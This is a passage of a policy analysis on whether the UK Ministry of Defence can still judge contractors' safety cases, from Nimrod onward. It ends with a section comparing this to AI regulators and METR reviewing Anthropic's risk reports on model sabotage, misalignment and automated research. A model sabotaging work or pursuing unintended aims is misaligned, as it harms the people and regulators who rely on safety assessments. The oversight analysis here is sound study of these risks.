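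The proposal came with difficult conditions. The ministry would have to build and keep a substantial "intelligent customer" to give the company tasks, question it and control it. Gray suggested putting this inside the part of the ministry that set requirements, although he had found anecdotal evidence that people there pressed project teams for low cost estimates. He did not think firewalls could manage the conflicts of interest, so the company would in effect be unable to bid for other MoD work. He also noted that in some similar schemes the new management barely reached below board level, which in this case would have left the same engineers checking the safety cases.

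A Go-Co might have helped DE&S to recruit, but the ministry would still have needed people able to judge the company's work, and would have had to hire them on the civil service pay that Gray blamed for the shortage. The plan also raised the question of who would sign for safety, since DE&S now reserves that responsibility for Crown servants.

The ministry dropped the plan in December 2013, when only one bidder was left. The sale of a stake in QinetiQ in 2002 had also ended with one acceptable bid. Hartley's case for markets depends on competition, but few companies are able and willing to take on work of this size and sensitivity. No company ever took over the work, so the plan's failure doesn't show that a company would have judged safety badly.

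### The Engineering Delivery Partner

The ministry then tried a more modest plan, in which DE&S would stay in government but buy much of its outside engineering help through one partner. On 5 October 2018 the Defence Secretary signed a contract with QinetiQ, which formed the Aurora Engineering Partnership with two other engineering firms, Atkins and BMT. Contracts Finder (2018), the government's register of contracts, lists the contract's value as £250 million over ten years.

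DE&S can use the contract to buy finished work, such as an analysis, or to hire a person or team for a particular role. An engineer on a DE&S project may therefore work for QinetiQ or one of its partners. At least on paper, under the Ministry of Defence's *The Engineering Delivery Partner Agreement* (2018), the ministry's own engineering managers request the work and the ministry accepts or rejects the result.

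One attraction was saving money. In QinetiQ's *Aurora partnership to help transform Defence engineering services* (2018), the partners promised savings through "financial discipline and transparent, simplified pricing", which describes a method but not an amount. The Ministry of Defence's *Schedule C*, part of the contract, requires a quarterly report on how well the two sides share the ministry's "financial baselines", with the aim of maximising savings. Measuring a saving requires an estimate of what the work would otherwise have cost. Unless someone who knows how long an engineering task should take makes that estimate, the ministry could record a saving against an inflated price.

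The agreement also has a clause on conflicts of interest and a separate compliance regime, with an appendix on "business appointments", the civil service's term for jobs that officials take after leaving. These rules have come to apply to more firms as the partnership has grown. By 2026 it had two more main partners, Frazer-Nash and KBR, and more than 380 companies in all, according to DE&S's *Typhoon Fleet Strengthened with £205M Engineering Delivery Partnership Contract*. For each task, somebody has to check whether the firm doing it has links to the supplier whose work it will examine.

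QinetiQ's *Aurora Engineering Partnership awarded £13m contract by Defence Equipment and Support* calls the partnership the ministry's "primary route for procuring engineering services". A single order under the partnership, for the Typhoon fighter, is worth £205 million over five years, not far below the value announced in 2018 for the whole contract. DE&S says the order supports 250 jobs. That is about £164,000 a year per job, though the price probably covers more than salaries.

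The Typhoon order includes airworthiness and safety expertise, which a project team needs to question a safety case. QinetiQ has supported the Typhoon since the programme began, so its staff may remember decisions that current officials never saw. This continuity is valuable to a ministry whose staff change posts often, but it also makes QinetiQ harder to replace, because a new adviser would have to learn the aircraft while the old one was leaving.

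DE&S has kept some control of the partnership. A DE&S director who also heads engineering and safety is responsible for it, according to the Aurora Engineering Partnership's *Engineering Delivery Partner Annual Review 2024* (2024). On another order, for future combat aircraft, a DE&S chief engineer said the partnership's specialists would "further reinforce" the in-house workforce. That is a good use of a contractor if the in-house engineers can direct the specialists and learn from them. If DE&S uses the specialists to fill posts it has stopped trying to recruit for, its own engineers will get less of the experience they need to judge such work.

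### Choosing an adviser and judging the advice

A ministry that cannot judge a contractor's work may also struggle to judge the adviser it hires to check that work. If it hired a second adviser to assess the first, it would face the same difficulty in choosing the second.

Suppose, for illustration, that one in five safety cases has a serious flaw. A careful adviser objects to 80% of the flawed cases and, by mistake, to 10% of the sound ones, while a careless adviser signs every case unread. The table shows, for each adviser, how likely a case is to be flawed when the adviser has not objected.

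| Who reviewed the case and raised no objection | Chance that it is flawed |
|---|---|
| One adviser known to be careless | 20% |
| One adviser, equally likely to be careful or careless | 14% |
| Two such advisers, working independently | 9% |
| One adviser known to be careful | 5% |

A ministry that can recognise a careful adviser gets more protection from that one person than from two advisers it picks blindly, and at about half the cost. The two advisers might do worse than the table shows, because they could share a mistaken belief, such as that an old aircraft must be safe.

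The ministry also needs to judge the adviser's objections. In this example, the careful adviser would object to 24 cases in every 100, including eight sound ones, so a contractor disputing an objection would be right a third of the time. The ministry could always side with the adviser, since catching 16 flawed cases might justify delaying eight sound ones. But officials who are waiting for urgent equipment will want exceptions, and they would have to understand the dispute to grant one sensibly.

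The ministry faced a similar dispute, about finance, when it sold QinetiQ shares in 2006. Three banks managed the sale for a commission. The sellers paid a fourth bank a fixed £1 million to criticise the others' advice, so that at least one bank's fee would not depend on the form of the sale. The three banks warned that telling the public they could buy shares through brokers might seem to favour wealthy investors. The fourth saw little harm in letting the public buy that way. The ministry did not publicise the option until late, and the National Audit Office concluded that publicising it from the start would have avoided bad publicity. Although the ministry had arranged its independent advice sensibly, it still had to decide which bank was right.

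The ministry can ask for accredited safety advisers, much as people who can't operate choose surgeons by their qualifications and past results. But a safety adviser's reputation is much less informative than a surgeon's. A surgeon's results usually appear within weeks or months, while a careless adviser may work for decades without an accident, because even badly flawed equipment seldom kills anyone in a given year.

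The MoD can give advisers a commercial reason to speak up. David, a safety consultant, warned that "he who pays the piper calls the tune", but reported that the MoD expected advisers to ask hard questions and had ended the contracts of some it did not find challenging enough. This works only if the MoD can tell a hard question from a long list of trivial ones.

The ministry could use a few experienced engineers to vet advisers for many projects, read samples of their work and help settle disputes with contractors. It would not need an expert in every subject on every team, or an endless series of advisers checking each other. The engineers would need enough time, and the authority to tell a project team that its adviser had missed something.

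### What the ministry can safely buy

Work is safest to buy when the ministry can define it, check the result and find another supplier if necessary.

| Work | Can the ministry buy it? | What its own staff still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements, tests and calculations | Yes | Decide what to measure and check a sample |
| Writing the safety case | Yes | Compare it with the real equipment and look for omissions |
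| A specialist's opinion on a narrow question | Yes, from someone with no stake in the answer | Ask the right question and weigh the contractor's reply |
| Long-term knowledge of one type of equipment | Partly | Keep enough of it to question the supplier and to change supplier |
| Choosing advisers and deciding what they will examine | No | Make the choice, with help if needed |
| Deciding between an adviser and a contractor | No | Understand the dispute well enough to give reasons |
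| Accepting the risk | No | Sign, and answer for the decision |

An outsider can help with the last three by explaining the options or arguing against the official's first choice. But refusal is the hardest to buy of the four abilities an intelligent customer needs, because an adviser can only recommend refusing.

It is hardest to say whether the ministry can buy in long-term knowledge of equipment, because it may not notice that it depends on a supplier until it tries to leave. The 2018 notice gives October 2028 as the end of the Engineering Delivery Partner contract, and the five-year Typhoon order will probably run beyond that date. Before then, the ministry could ask its own Typhoon engineers to review some of QinetiQ's safety advice without the company's help. If they cannot, the ministry will be in a weak position to negotiate the next contract.

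## Has the MoD rebuilt its competence since 2009?

Two long reports on the ministry's shortcomings came out in October 2009. In Bernard Gray's review of defence buying, published on 15 October, the evidence on skills was mainly about the pay of managers and finance staff. In the Nimrod Review, published on 28 October, Haddon-Cave was more concerned about engineers, and about an organisation that had stopped valuing them.

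The ministry created a regulator for military flying, largely as Haddon-Cave proposed, and later gave DE&S more freedom over pay and hiring. The regulator could warn a project team that was short of competent engineers, and the new freedoms were supposed to help the team hire them.

### Ten weaknesses and their remedies

Chapter 24 of the Nimrod Review lists ten weaknesses in how the ministry managed its people. BAFF, a staff association for the armed forces, reproduces the list in its *Nimrod Review*. Haddon-Cave formally recommended a "New Personnel Strategy" to address each weakness, and several of his recommendations in other chapters deal with the same problems more concretely.

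The table pairs each weakness with the closest remedy. The outcomes come from *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations*, in which the MAA External Audit Panel compared what the ministry promised in 2009 with what the panel found in 2012.

| Weakness | Closest remedy in the Review | What the ministry did |
|---|---|---|
| Undervalued engineers and diluted engineering skills | A Chief Engineer for each armed service | Each service appointed one |
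| No requirement for engineers to have professional status | Chartered status and front-line aircraft experience for engineers in airworthiness posts, from squadron leader level upward | Required both, though the auditors heard doubts about what experience should count for civilians |
| Declining ability to act as an intelligent customer | Identify the skills and experience the role needs | Promised a review; the auditors did not establish the result |
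| Rivalry between the services over jobs | A single airworthiness regulator for all three | Created one in 2010 |
| Two-year postings | The general personnel strategy | Agreed in principle, if it fitted wider personnel policy |
| Constant renaming of posts | The general personnel strategy | The same |
| One person holding two posts, and posts left empty | A dedicated project engineer in each project team | Made this the norm, but at least one team leader still held both jobs |
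| Too few trained safety engineers | Compulsory training, and a professional body for safety experts | Introduced courses but refused to create the body, preferring existing ones |
| Promotion and rewards for "change" | Remove "change objectives" from officers' terms of appointment | Kept them, and promised to remind staff to consider safety |
| Shortage of people, and fading skills | Review the staffing of project teams | Recommended a tool for comparing a team's tasks with its qualified civilians |

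The ministry made the most progress where it could set requirements by regulation. For example, a regulation can require a Chartered Engineer, a title that the engineering institutions award for proven competence, and an auditor can check the certificate. The ministry was much more cautious about changing people's careers. Under its reply, ambitious officers would still have objectives to deliver change, but they would also be reminded about safety.

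The ministry also rejected two name changes he had proposed. He wanted DE&S's "Director General Change" to become "Director General Stability", and safety cases to become "risk cases". The ministry replied to the second proposal that new names cause confusion, a problem he had listed as the sixth weakness.

Short postings seem to have survived, at least on Ajax, where the people in charge kept changing.

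The third weakness matters most here, and the ministry's response to it is the hardest to trace. The ministry promised to review the role of its staff, particularly military staff, in buying equipment, so that people with the right experience and confidence could act as intelligent customers. The 2012 auditors thought finding and keeping qualified people would "remain a challenge". They did not find out whether the staff who dealt with industry were effective.

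The MAA External Audit Panel (2017) reports that its predecessors were satisfied in 2014 that the ministry had implemented the Nimrod recommendations as intended. But their verdict probably did not cover most of the recommendations on personnel and industry. The panel's job was to assess the aviation regulator, and in 2012 the auditors had treated most of those recommendations as outside that job.

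### A regulator for military flying

The Military Aviation Authority began work on 1 April 2010 under an air marshal who reported to the ministry's most senior civil servant. It rewrote the airworthiness rules, took over certifying new aircraft types and sent trained auditors to the people who flew and supported aircraft. It also set the qualifications for the leaders and chief engineers of aircraft project teams, and endorses the engineers individually. When Baber led the Nimrod team, no one outside his chain of command had to do this.

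Engineers in airworthiness posts can now also take concerns to the regulator without going through their usual superiors, and the 2012 auditors confirmed that this worked. A similar route might have helped the scientists who doubted the Ajax calculator, but the aviation rules did not apply to a land vehicle.

Haddon-Cave wanted the ministry to bring safety cases in-house and have the regulator own them. The ministry instead gave ownership to the Duty Holders once an aircraft was in service, and the regulator would audit the cases. The ministry also warned that it would "still rely upon industry to provide the initial design safety case".

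There are good reasons for both decisions. A regulator that owned a safety case would be auditing its own work, and the manufacturer knows the design best. However, the ministry still needs engineers who can tell whether the manufacturer's argument is sound, which it lacked in 2004. The auditors did find that the people who flew and repaired aircraft were increasingly involved in safety cases, which had not happened on the Nimrod.

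Haddon-Cave also wanted ring-fenced money and staff for the regulator. The ministry preferred to let the regulator compete for resources in the usual way, and by 2012 it had never been fully staffed. Some of its posts had come from DE&S and the RAF's headquarters, and many of the people in them were probably already doing regulatory work. But a new regulator needs the same experienced engineers as the project teams it regulates, and the ministry did not have enough for both.

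This shortage weakened the analysis of defects. In 2009 the ministry said the regulator would study trends in maintenance data independently, work that the Defence Logistics Organisation had cut back before the accident. By 2012 the plan had shifted towards having the regulator check that other organisations did the analysis. The regulator had a better system for reporting incidents, but the team running it had been too busy with other priorities to make full use of the data.

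### One safety authority for all equipment

In 2015 the ministry extended independent safety regulation beyond aircraft by creating the Defence Safety Authority. A later report by the Authority cites a charter of 24 March 2015 that established it as an independent regulator and investigator. It took in the Military Aviation Authority, the accident investigators, and the regulators for ships, land systems, nuclear safety, explosives, fuel, transport and fire, according to its own list from its first year.

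The Defence Safety Authority can order an organisation to correct a fault, restrict what it does, or take the matter to ministers. Its *DSA Annual Assurance Report April 2025 to March 2026* (2026) records a use of these powers on the armed forces themselves, a notice that stopped all crewed flying at one RAF unit. The authority began that year with 35 enforcement actions open, added 20 and closed 11, leaving 44. Many of these concern fuel and gas installations that take years to repair, so the rising total is a poor measure of the skills of the ministry's engineers.

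The authority has had less success on land. The land regulator's rules now provide for the independent certification that Ajax and the Jackal lacked. But in 2025-26 the authority rated the Army's certification "Unsatisfactory", the lowest of its four grades, because funding and resources were still short and the process was still immature.

Regulators can also draw attention to the shortage of engineers without reducing it. If an auditor reports that a project team lacks a vibration specialist, the report is useful only if somebody then pays for one and a specialist is willing to take the job.

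### Pay and hiring at DE&S

After the plan for a private company to run DE&S collapsed in December 2013, the ministry tried to get some of the same benefits inside government. In April 2014 it made DE&S a "bespoke trading entity", with more freedom over hiring and pay than other parts of the civil service, within an agreed budget. Gray, who had recommended market salaries, was by then in charge of DE&S and could act on that recommendation.

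This freedom over pay addressed an obstacle, since managers can't recruit engineers by offering less than they already earn. But Gray's argument was about commercial and project skills at least as much as engineering. An organisation can use the same freedom to hire better accountants, and its total pay must still stay within its budget.

It is hard to find evidence that the freedoms solved the problem for engineers. Eight years later, in the Defence Safety Authority's *DSA annual assurance report April 2021 to March 2022* (2022), its then head, Air Marshal Steve Shell, warned that competition from private employers would make it difficult to find enough qualified people across defence. In 2025-26 the authority was still blaming attrition and "recruitment constraints" for the gap between DE&S's workload and its skills.

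Freedom over pay can also work against staff when money is short. In August 2026 the civil service union PCS objected that DE&S planned to delay its 2026-27 pay award until the following year (Civil Service World, *Civil service union ‘alarmed’ at MoD agency’s plans to delay pay rise*, 2026). PCS's complaint was about financial hardship rather than engineers leaving, but a late pay rise would presumably give an engineer with an offer from industry another reason to leave.

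A fair test of the 2014 reform would compare how many experienced engineers DE&S hired and lost in the years before and after it, and where those who left went. DE&S's published headcount for its engineering function is not enough for this test, because it does not show how many posts are empty or how many staff have worked on the equipment they oversee.

### More than ten years of warnings

The safety authority's annual reports are the best continuous evidence on the shortage. They cover all of defence, including operators, medics and firefighters, so only part of what they describe concerns people who judge contractors' work.

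The Defence Safety Authority's *Annual Assurance Report April 2015* put the shortage of suitably qualified and experienced people first among the safety risks, ahead of mid-air collisions and unsafe fuel installations. By 2017-18 the Defence Safety Authority (2018) saw "discernible progress". But Air Marshal Sue Gray, who ran the authority soon afterwards, called the shortage an enduring concern "for the last 14 years", according to The Ferret, a Scottish investigative news site. That would date the concern to about 2005, when BAE Systems and the project team were finishing the Nimrod safety case.

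For 2019-20 the Defence Safety Authority again reported signs of progress on "seemingly intractable issues", while repeating word for word the previous year's sentence about the need for enough qualified people. In its *DSA annual assurance report April 2022 to March 2023* (2023), the authority named the shortage of qualified people as one of its two greatest concerns. In 2025-26 it called the shortage the "most significant and persistent constraint on improvement".

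The latest report, from the Defence Safety Authority, is also the most specific about the consequences. The authority found posts that were empty, filled by underqualified people or dependent on a single expert. It concluded that this made organisations less able to define what they needed, "critically challenge suppliers or delivery partners", make informed decisions and hold others to account. These are close to the abilities an intelligent customer needs. The authority also warned of conditions in which "compliance is maintained on paper, but not in reality", a description that also fits the Nimrod safety case from 20 years earlier.

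The authority does not give every organisation the same poor marks. For safety in 2025-26, it rated three of eight organisations "Moderate", the second-highest grade, and the other five, including DE&S, "Limited", the grade below. This variation weakens the objection that regulators tend to find problems in whatever they inspect. The authority does have an interest in arguing for more staff, however, since it has vacancies among its own fire regulators.

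| Organisation | Safety rating, 2025-26 | What the authority found about skills or safety cases |
|---|---|---|
| RAF (Air Command) | Moderate | Strong in aviation, but short of engineers and supervisors |
| Defence Science and Technology Laboratory | Moderate | Safety cases were the weakest part of its system |
| DE&S | Limited | A "marked skills-to-task imbalance" |
| Army | Limited | Gaps in safety cases and in the certification of equipment |
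| Royal Navy | Limited | Shortages of qualified people, though aviation safety cases had improved |

Aviation does comparatively well, and it is where the ministry followed Haddon-Cave's recommendations most closely. This is some evidence that the reforms worked, but it is not conclusive, because military aviation already had stronger traditions of checking than the land forces did. The other two organisations rated "Moderate" are the ministry's laboratory and its chart-making office, whose work is very different from flying.

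The ratings also cover much more than engineering judgement. An organisation with a strong reporting culture and committed leaders can get a good grade even if its safety cases are poor, as the laboratory's result shows.

### What nobody counts in public

In 1989 a minister could tell Parliament how many vacancies the Procurement Executive had for scientists and engineers. The safety authority's 2025-26 report describes a shortage across nearly all of defence but does not quantify it. The authority's individual regulators write more detailed reports, which circulate within defence. Without figures, an outsider cannot tell whether the shortage is getting worse or the authority is just describing it more forcefully.

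The National Audit Office found in *Ensuring sufficient skilled military personnel* (2018) that the armed forces were 8,200 short of the full-time trained personnel they needed. It chose engineers as one of three groups to study in detail, but the shortfall figure covers every military trade and excludes the civilians who make up much of Defence Equipment and Support (DE&S).

Even if the ministry published vacancy figures, a fall in the vacancy rate wouldn't necessarily mean it had hired more engineers. A team with 100 engineering posts and 80 engineers has a vacancy rate of 20%. If managers abolish 15 of the empty posts, the rate drops to about 6%, but the team still has 80 engineers. It would be more useful to know the number of engineers, their years of experience with the equipment, and how many safety cases each has to review.

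Nuclear work is even harder to judge from outside. The authority's published ratings omit the Defence Nuclear Organisation, which oversees submarines and warheads, because the authority reports on it at a higher security classification. It does disclose that shortages of qualified people and problems with basic safety cases persist at the naval bases at Clyde and Devonport. It also praises the Navy's "first-class" response to serious criticism of its submarine flotilla the year before. Secrecy about reactors and warheads is understandable, but publishing the number of vacant safety engineering posts would seem to reveal much less than describing the engineers' work.

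Publication has also been slow, though it is improving. The ministry published the Defence Safety Authority's *DSA annual assurance report April 2023 to March 2024* (2025) on 27 March 2025, almost a year after the period it covers. The *DSA annual assurance report April 2024 to March 2025* (2025) took just under six months, and the latest report took about five. With a year's delay, Parliament may learn of a shortage after the ministry has reorganised the people concerned.

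### The reforms of 2025

The ministry has since reorganised again, putting DE&S into the National Armaments Director Group. It prepared for this more carefully than for the creation of the Defence Logistics Organisation in 2000, when no one assessed the combined effect of the changes on safety. The reformers carried out an Organisational Safety Assessment before the new structure took effect on 1 April 2026, and the safety authority commended them for it.

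But the authority also found that DE&S's own restructuring had weakened its technical work, at least for a time. The operating centres, which group related projects, lost control of their staff and funding. A central system then assigned people based on availability, and not always to the most important tasks. DE&S moved some qualified specialists into "people-coaching roles". These moves, together with a temporary freeze connected to a new way of managing staff, left gaps in technical checking and contract oversight.

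Some of this resembles what happened before 2006. Each change has a sensible purpose, since moving engineers between projects should make better use of scarce people and someone has to look after their careers. But an engineer who reviews a different type of equipment every few months will not get to know any one type well enough to notice what a contractor has left out.

However, DE&S has re-established senior safety posts and adjusted the new structure, and the authority expects these changes to help. It thought DE&S's first unified safety management system could become an example to the rest of defence. DE&S has also stopped some activities because it could not do them safely. The authority rightly counts this as a failure to deliver equipment, but stopping them shows that DE&S is more willing to refuse than the Nimrod team was.

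Senior leaders' response was weaker. The authority saw "limited observable collective action" by the Defence Safety Committee, the ministry's top safety forum, in response to its previous annual report. It also cautioned against hasty changes to the Duty Holder system, which the ministry has built from the lessons of past accidents.

In evidence to MPs, Dr Curtis gave one reason why defence reforms so often disappoint. He argued that the ministry needs one culture for fighting and another for managing a multibillion-pound business, but that its people join young and absorb the culture of their own service. This helps to explain why officers on short tours might treat a technical objection as an obstacle to overcome. His argument applies less to DE&S's civilian engineers, many of whom never served, or to the contractors who let the ministry down over the Nimrod.

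### Could a smaller workforce with better tools do the job?

The ministry plans to spend less on civil servants while it rearms. The Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 recommended cutting their cost by at least 10% by 2030, with more emphasis on productivity and skills. The argument is that automation can take over routine work, so that fewer, better-qualified people can concentrate on the rest.

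Digital engineering could help the ministry's engineers. If a contractor shares a detailed computer model of a vehicle, they can inspect the design without waiting for drawings and test how a change to one part affects another. A good model of Ajax might have shown earlier how the vehicle, headset and intercom would together affect the noise reaching a soldier's ear. Software can also search thousands of defect reports for trends, which the RAF once needed a group of analysts to do.

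Some evidence supports the more modest of these benefits. The safety authority says new digital systems in the Army and the RAF have given commanders a clearer view of risks and the checks on them. But it also found that the Navy's risk data was fragmented and that safety documents at the ministry's laboratory were scattered across several repositories. The ministry would have to fix such problems before it could rely on software to replace people.

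Better tools would help most with understanding a contractor's answer. They are less likely to reveal what the contractor never considered, because a model includes only the effects somebody thought to put in it. An engineer also has to know when to distrust the model. The ministry had trouble with Ajax's exposure calculator, a digital tool, because the people relying on it could not judge it.

The work is also growing. As an illustration, with 10% fewer engineers and 20% more safety cases, each engineer would have to review a third more cases. The authority already sees drones and other new equipment arriving by accelerated routes, often through organisations with little experience of safety assurance. Some of it enters service without complying with the law, or without anyone having shown that its risks are as low as reasonably practicable. Accelerated purchases leave less time for review,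 so they need reviewers who can recognise a weak argument quickly.

The ministry could shrink its workforce and still make it more competent if it spared technical posts, as the Procurement Executive mostly did in the 1970s. The recent recruitment freezes seem less selective. The authority lists them among the causes of the shortage of qualified people, and has asked the ministry to staff safety-critical posts in proportion to the risks it runs. It defines these posts to include people who give leaders competent advice on safety, which should cover engineers who review contractors' safety cases.

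Cutting civilian staff can save only a small amount compared with the cost of equipment. The National Audit Office put the cost of the civilian workforce at £2.5 billion in 2017-18, or 7% of the defence budget. Cutting that by a tenth would save £250 million a year. The cost overrun on the first Astute submarines exceeded five years of such savings, although better engineers would have prevented only some of it.

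A target based on cost also puts engineers' jobs at particular risk. If DE&S uses its freedom to pay engineers market rates, they become some of its most expensive staff, and a manager who must save 10% can save more by cutting a few engineers than by cutting the same number of clerks. The pay rises meant to attract engineers could therefore make them the first to be cut, unless the ministry protects their posts.

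## Do the bodies overseeing AI have the staff to judge developers' safety cases?

The MoD lost much of its engineering expertise, while the bodies that oversee AI developers are only a few years old and still building theirs. They compete with those developers for the same people. Otherwise their problem is the same as the ministry's, because the company that builds an AI model knows far more about it than the people who have to judge whether it is safe.

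### What developers write

In October 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which concluded that there was a very low, but not fully negligible, risk of its models acting on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. An internal team and METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests advanced AI, reviewed the report. *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, describes Anthropic as the first developer to have made "something like a safety case for a model".

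Anthropic's later reports are longer and cover more kinds of risk. The section of its *Risk Report* (2026) on misalignment, meaning AI systems acting on aims their developers did not intend, fills more than 60 pages. It makes eight main claims, some of which rest on narrower ones, as in the Military Aviation Authority's aircraft example. One claim is that the company has considered the threats that matter. Anyone writing a military safety case has to justify the same assumption about hazards, which is the hardest one for an outsider to check.

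### Who may examine the argument

The European Commission's AI Office enforces the European Union's AI Act. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand access to the most advanced models (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). It can also interview a company's staff, and the Commission can fine the company or cut off its access to the EU market (McNeil, 2026, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*). The office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

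The team behind these powers is small. Stan puts the evaluation unit at 36 staff, while McNeil reports that the office was adding 38 people to monitor companies. These may be two counts of the same team. Eight think tanks have asked the Commission to raise the number of staff to 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a Czech news item. In October 2026, Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* described wider criticism of the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

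The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, has tested Claude models, but the government set it up without any legal power to make a developer hand over a model. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Commerce Department. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says that advanced models in effect already need the Trump administration's approval before release, and that one of the bills now before Congress would make this a formal requirement.

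Outside evaluators such as METR have no official powers and see only what developers agree to show them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot assessment described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

### A review from start to finish

METR has published an unusually full account of a review it carried out in spring 2026. It examined Anthropic's argument that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. One concern is that an AI able to do AI researchers' work could make AI advance much faster. Anthropic reasoned that the model could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company, so the risk was very low in every field of research. Most of Anthropic's automated tests had become too easy for the model, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

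METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* lists what the reviewers saw. On 6 March Anthropic gave a small METR team a private supplement containing an internal review of the report, some results of monitoring for faster research, the survey questions, and details of how the company had followed up on the answers. METR also had material from an earlier review, including replies to more than two dozen questions. The team could talk to Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel. It sent the company a list of disagreements on 25 March, a draft on 14 April and the finished review on 27 April, just over seven weeks after it began.

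The survey's main question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so a researcher who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 45%.

Five of the 16 had at first answered differently. Three thought the replacement was likely, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. But METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question.

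| Anthropic's evidence or reasoning | METR's objection | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| No participant believed the model met the threshold | One had not directly answered | METR expected a correction and dropped the objection |
| All the other answers were "below 50%" | The true figure could be anywhere from 0 to 50% | Objection stood; METR suggested adding an option below 1% |
| Staff can judge what the model could do | METR's own experiments suggest people judge AI's effect on their work poorly | Objection stood |
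| Automation of AI research would give early warning of automation in other fields | The report did not argue for this | Objection stood |
| The model could not fully automate research | AI that ran every experiment while people chose the direction could still speed up progress enormously | Objection stood |

METR counted the small sample of 16 researchers as a minor weakness. Adapting the calculation for the fleet with no fires shows how little their answers prove. Even if Anthropic had chosen the 16 at random and none had thought the model could do the job, as many as 17% of its researchers might still have thought it could.

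METR (2026) concluded that the evidence in the report was inadequate and that it would probably have rejected the report's conclusion on that evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests, and because nobody had credibly reported the model automating a risky field of science during months of public use. The lack of such reports is better evidence than the Nimrod's 30 years without a fire. A dangerous fault in an aircraft can stay hidden for decades, but somebody would probably notice within months if a widely used model could do a scientist's whole job. However, such evidence exists only after release, so it cannot help a reviewer decide whether to allow the release.

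METR was a much better reviewer than QinetiQ had been on the Nimrod. It read the argument, asked for the data behind it and found a result that Anthropic had reported incorrectly. It also published its reviews of both the original report and the version it expected after corrections, so readers can see which objections it withdrew and why. But METR could not delay the model, and Anthropic could veto publication of the review. Anthropic did not use the veto or remove anything, and METR wants future agreements to allow the company only to make redactions.

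Earlier, METR took three weeks to review Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by the same model. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, Anthropic showed METR the unredacted text and then revised it in response to a first draft of the review. METR withdrew two significant objections and six minor ones. It agreed from the start that the risk was very low but not negligible.

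### More access, and more redactions

METR's later reviews show how much access can vary, even with the same company. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of its August report. They called their review relatively lightweight and expected different terms in future.

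METR's study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research went much deeper. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test results, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment from Anthropic.

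Access to private documents made a difference. The public version of Anthropic's August report said that AI had sped up the company's research by a large amount, but less than twofold. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below twofold and said that a larger speed-up than twofold was plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

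METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, so the public could not check it. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. Competition is a real reason for secrecy, but a government that relies on such a review has to trust METR's judgement, much as the MoD had to trust QinetiQ's.

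These reviews also give a rough idea of how many people the work needs. Reviewing one kind of risk at one company took two and a half people 11 weeks, or about 27 person-weeks. If all 36 people in the EU's unit worked 44 weeks a year on nothing else, they could complete fewer than 60 such reviews a year. If, for illustration, ten developers each needed four kinds of risk reviewed three times a year, the 120 reviews would take about 75 people. The unit could do shorter reviews or concentrate on the riskiest models, but its staff also have to write requests, read replies and possibly prepare legal cases.

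### How the reviewers compare with an intelligent customer

METR has fairly clearly shown two of the four abilities an intelligent customer needs. It understood Anthropic's argument about AI research well enough to criticise its method, and it found omissions, such as the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research without fully automating it. But its expertise is narrow. METR said it lacked the expertise in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to look deeply into whether AI research would give early warning of automation in other fields. Government institutes should find it easier to consult specialists in those subjects, some of whose knowledge is secret.

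Outside evaluators have the least influence over what evidence a developer produces. METR could recommend a better survey, but only after Anthropic had built its argument on a poor one. The MoD's project teams can require data in a contract before the design exists, although they failed to do so for the Chinook Mk3. The AI Office can require information by law, but it has to know what to ask for, because a developer can answer an imprecise question truthfully without revealing much.

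METR cannot refuse a safety case either. The European Commission can in effect refuse one by shutting a model out of the EU market, but it would have to defend that decision against a company with more engineers and more data. It would probably hesitate to use this power if its own staff could not explain what was wrong with the developer's argument.

### A regulator is not a customer

The comparison with the MoD is limited because the ministry buys the equipment, can refuse to accept it and sends its own people to use it. An AI regulator does not buy the systems it assesses, and the risk falls on the public, including people in countries with no say in the decision.

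This makes an AI regulator more like the nuclear inspectors who rejected the Trawsfynydd safety case than like the Nimrod project team. It should find it easier to reject a safety case, because it isn't waiting for the product and has no delivery date to meet. But its government may still press it to approve a model expected to bring economic growth or an advantage over a rival country.

The operator of a British nuclear power station has to be an "intelligent customer", with enough expertise to judge its contractors' work, and nuclear inspectors check that it is. The developer of an advanced AI model often designs the model, operates it and writes its safety case. Businesses buy access to the model, but few of them have the information or the staff to question the safety case. Reviewers of AI safety cases therefore have to do checks that a nuclear operator would have done before the inspectors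 arrived.

An internal team at Anthropic reviews the company's risk reports, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for an external review. Zvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not requested one for the August report.

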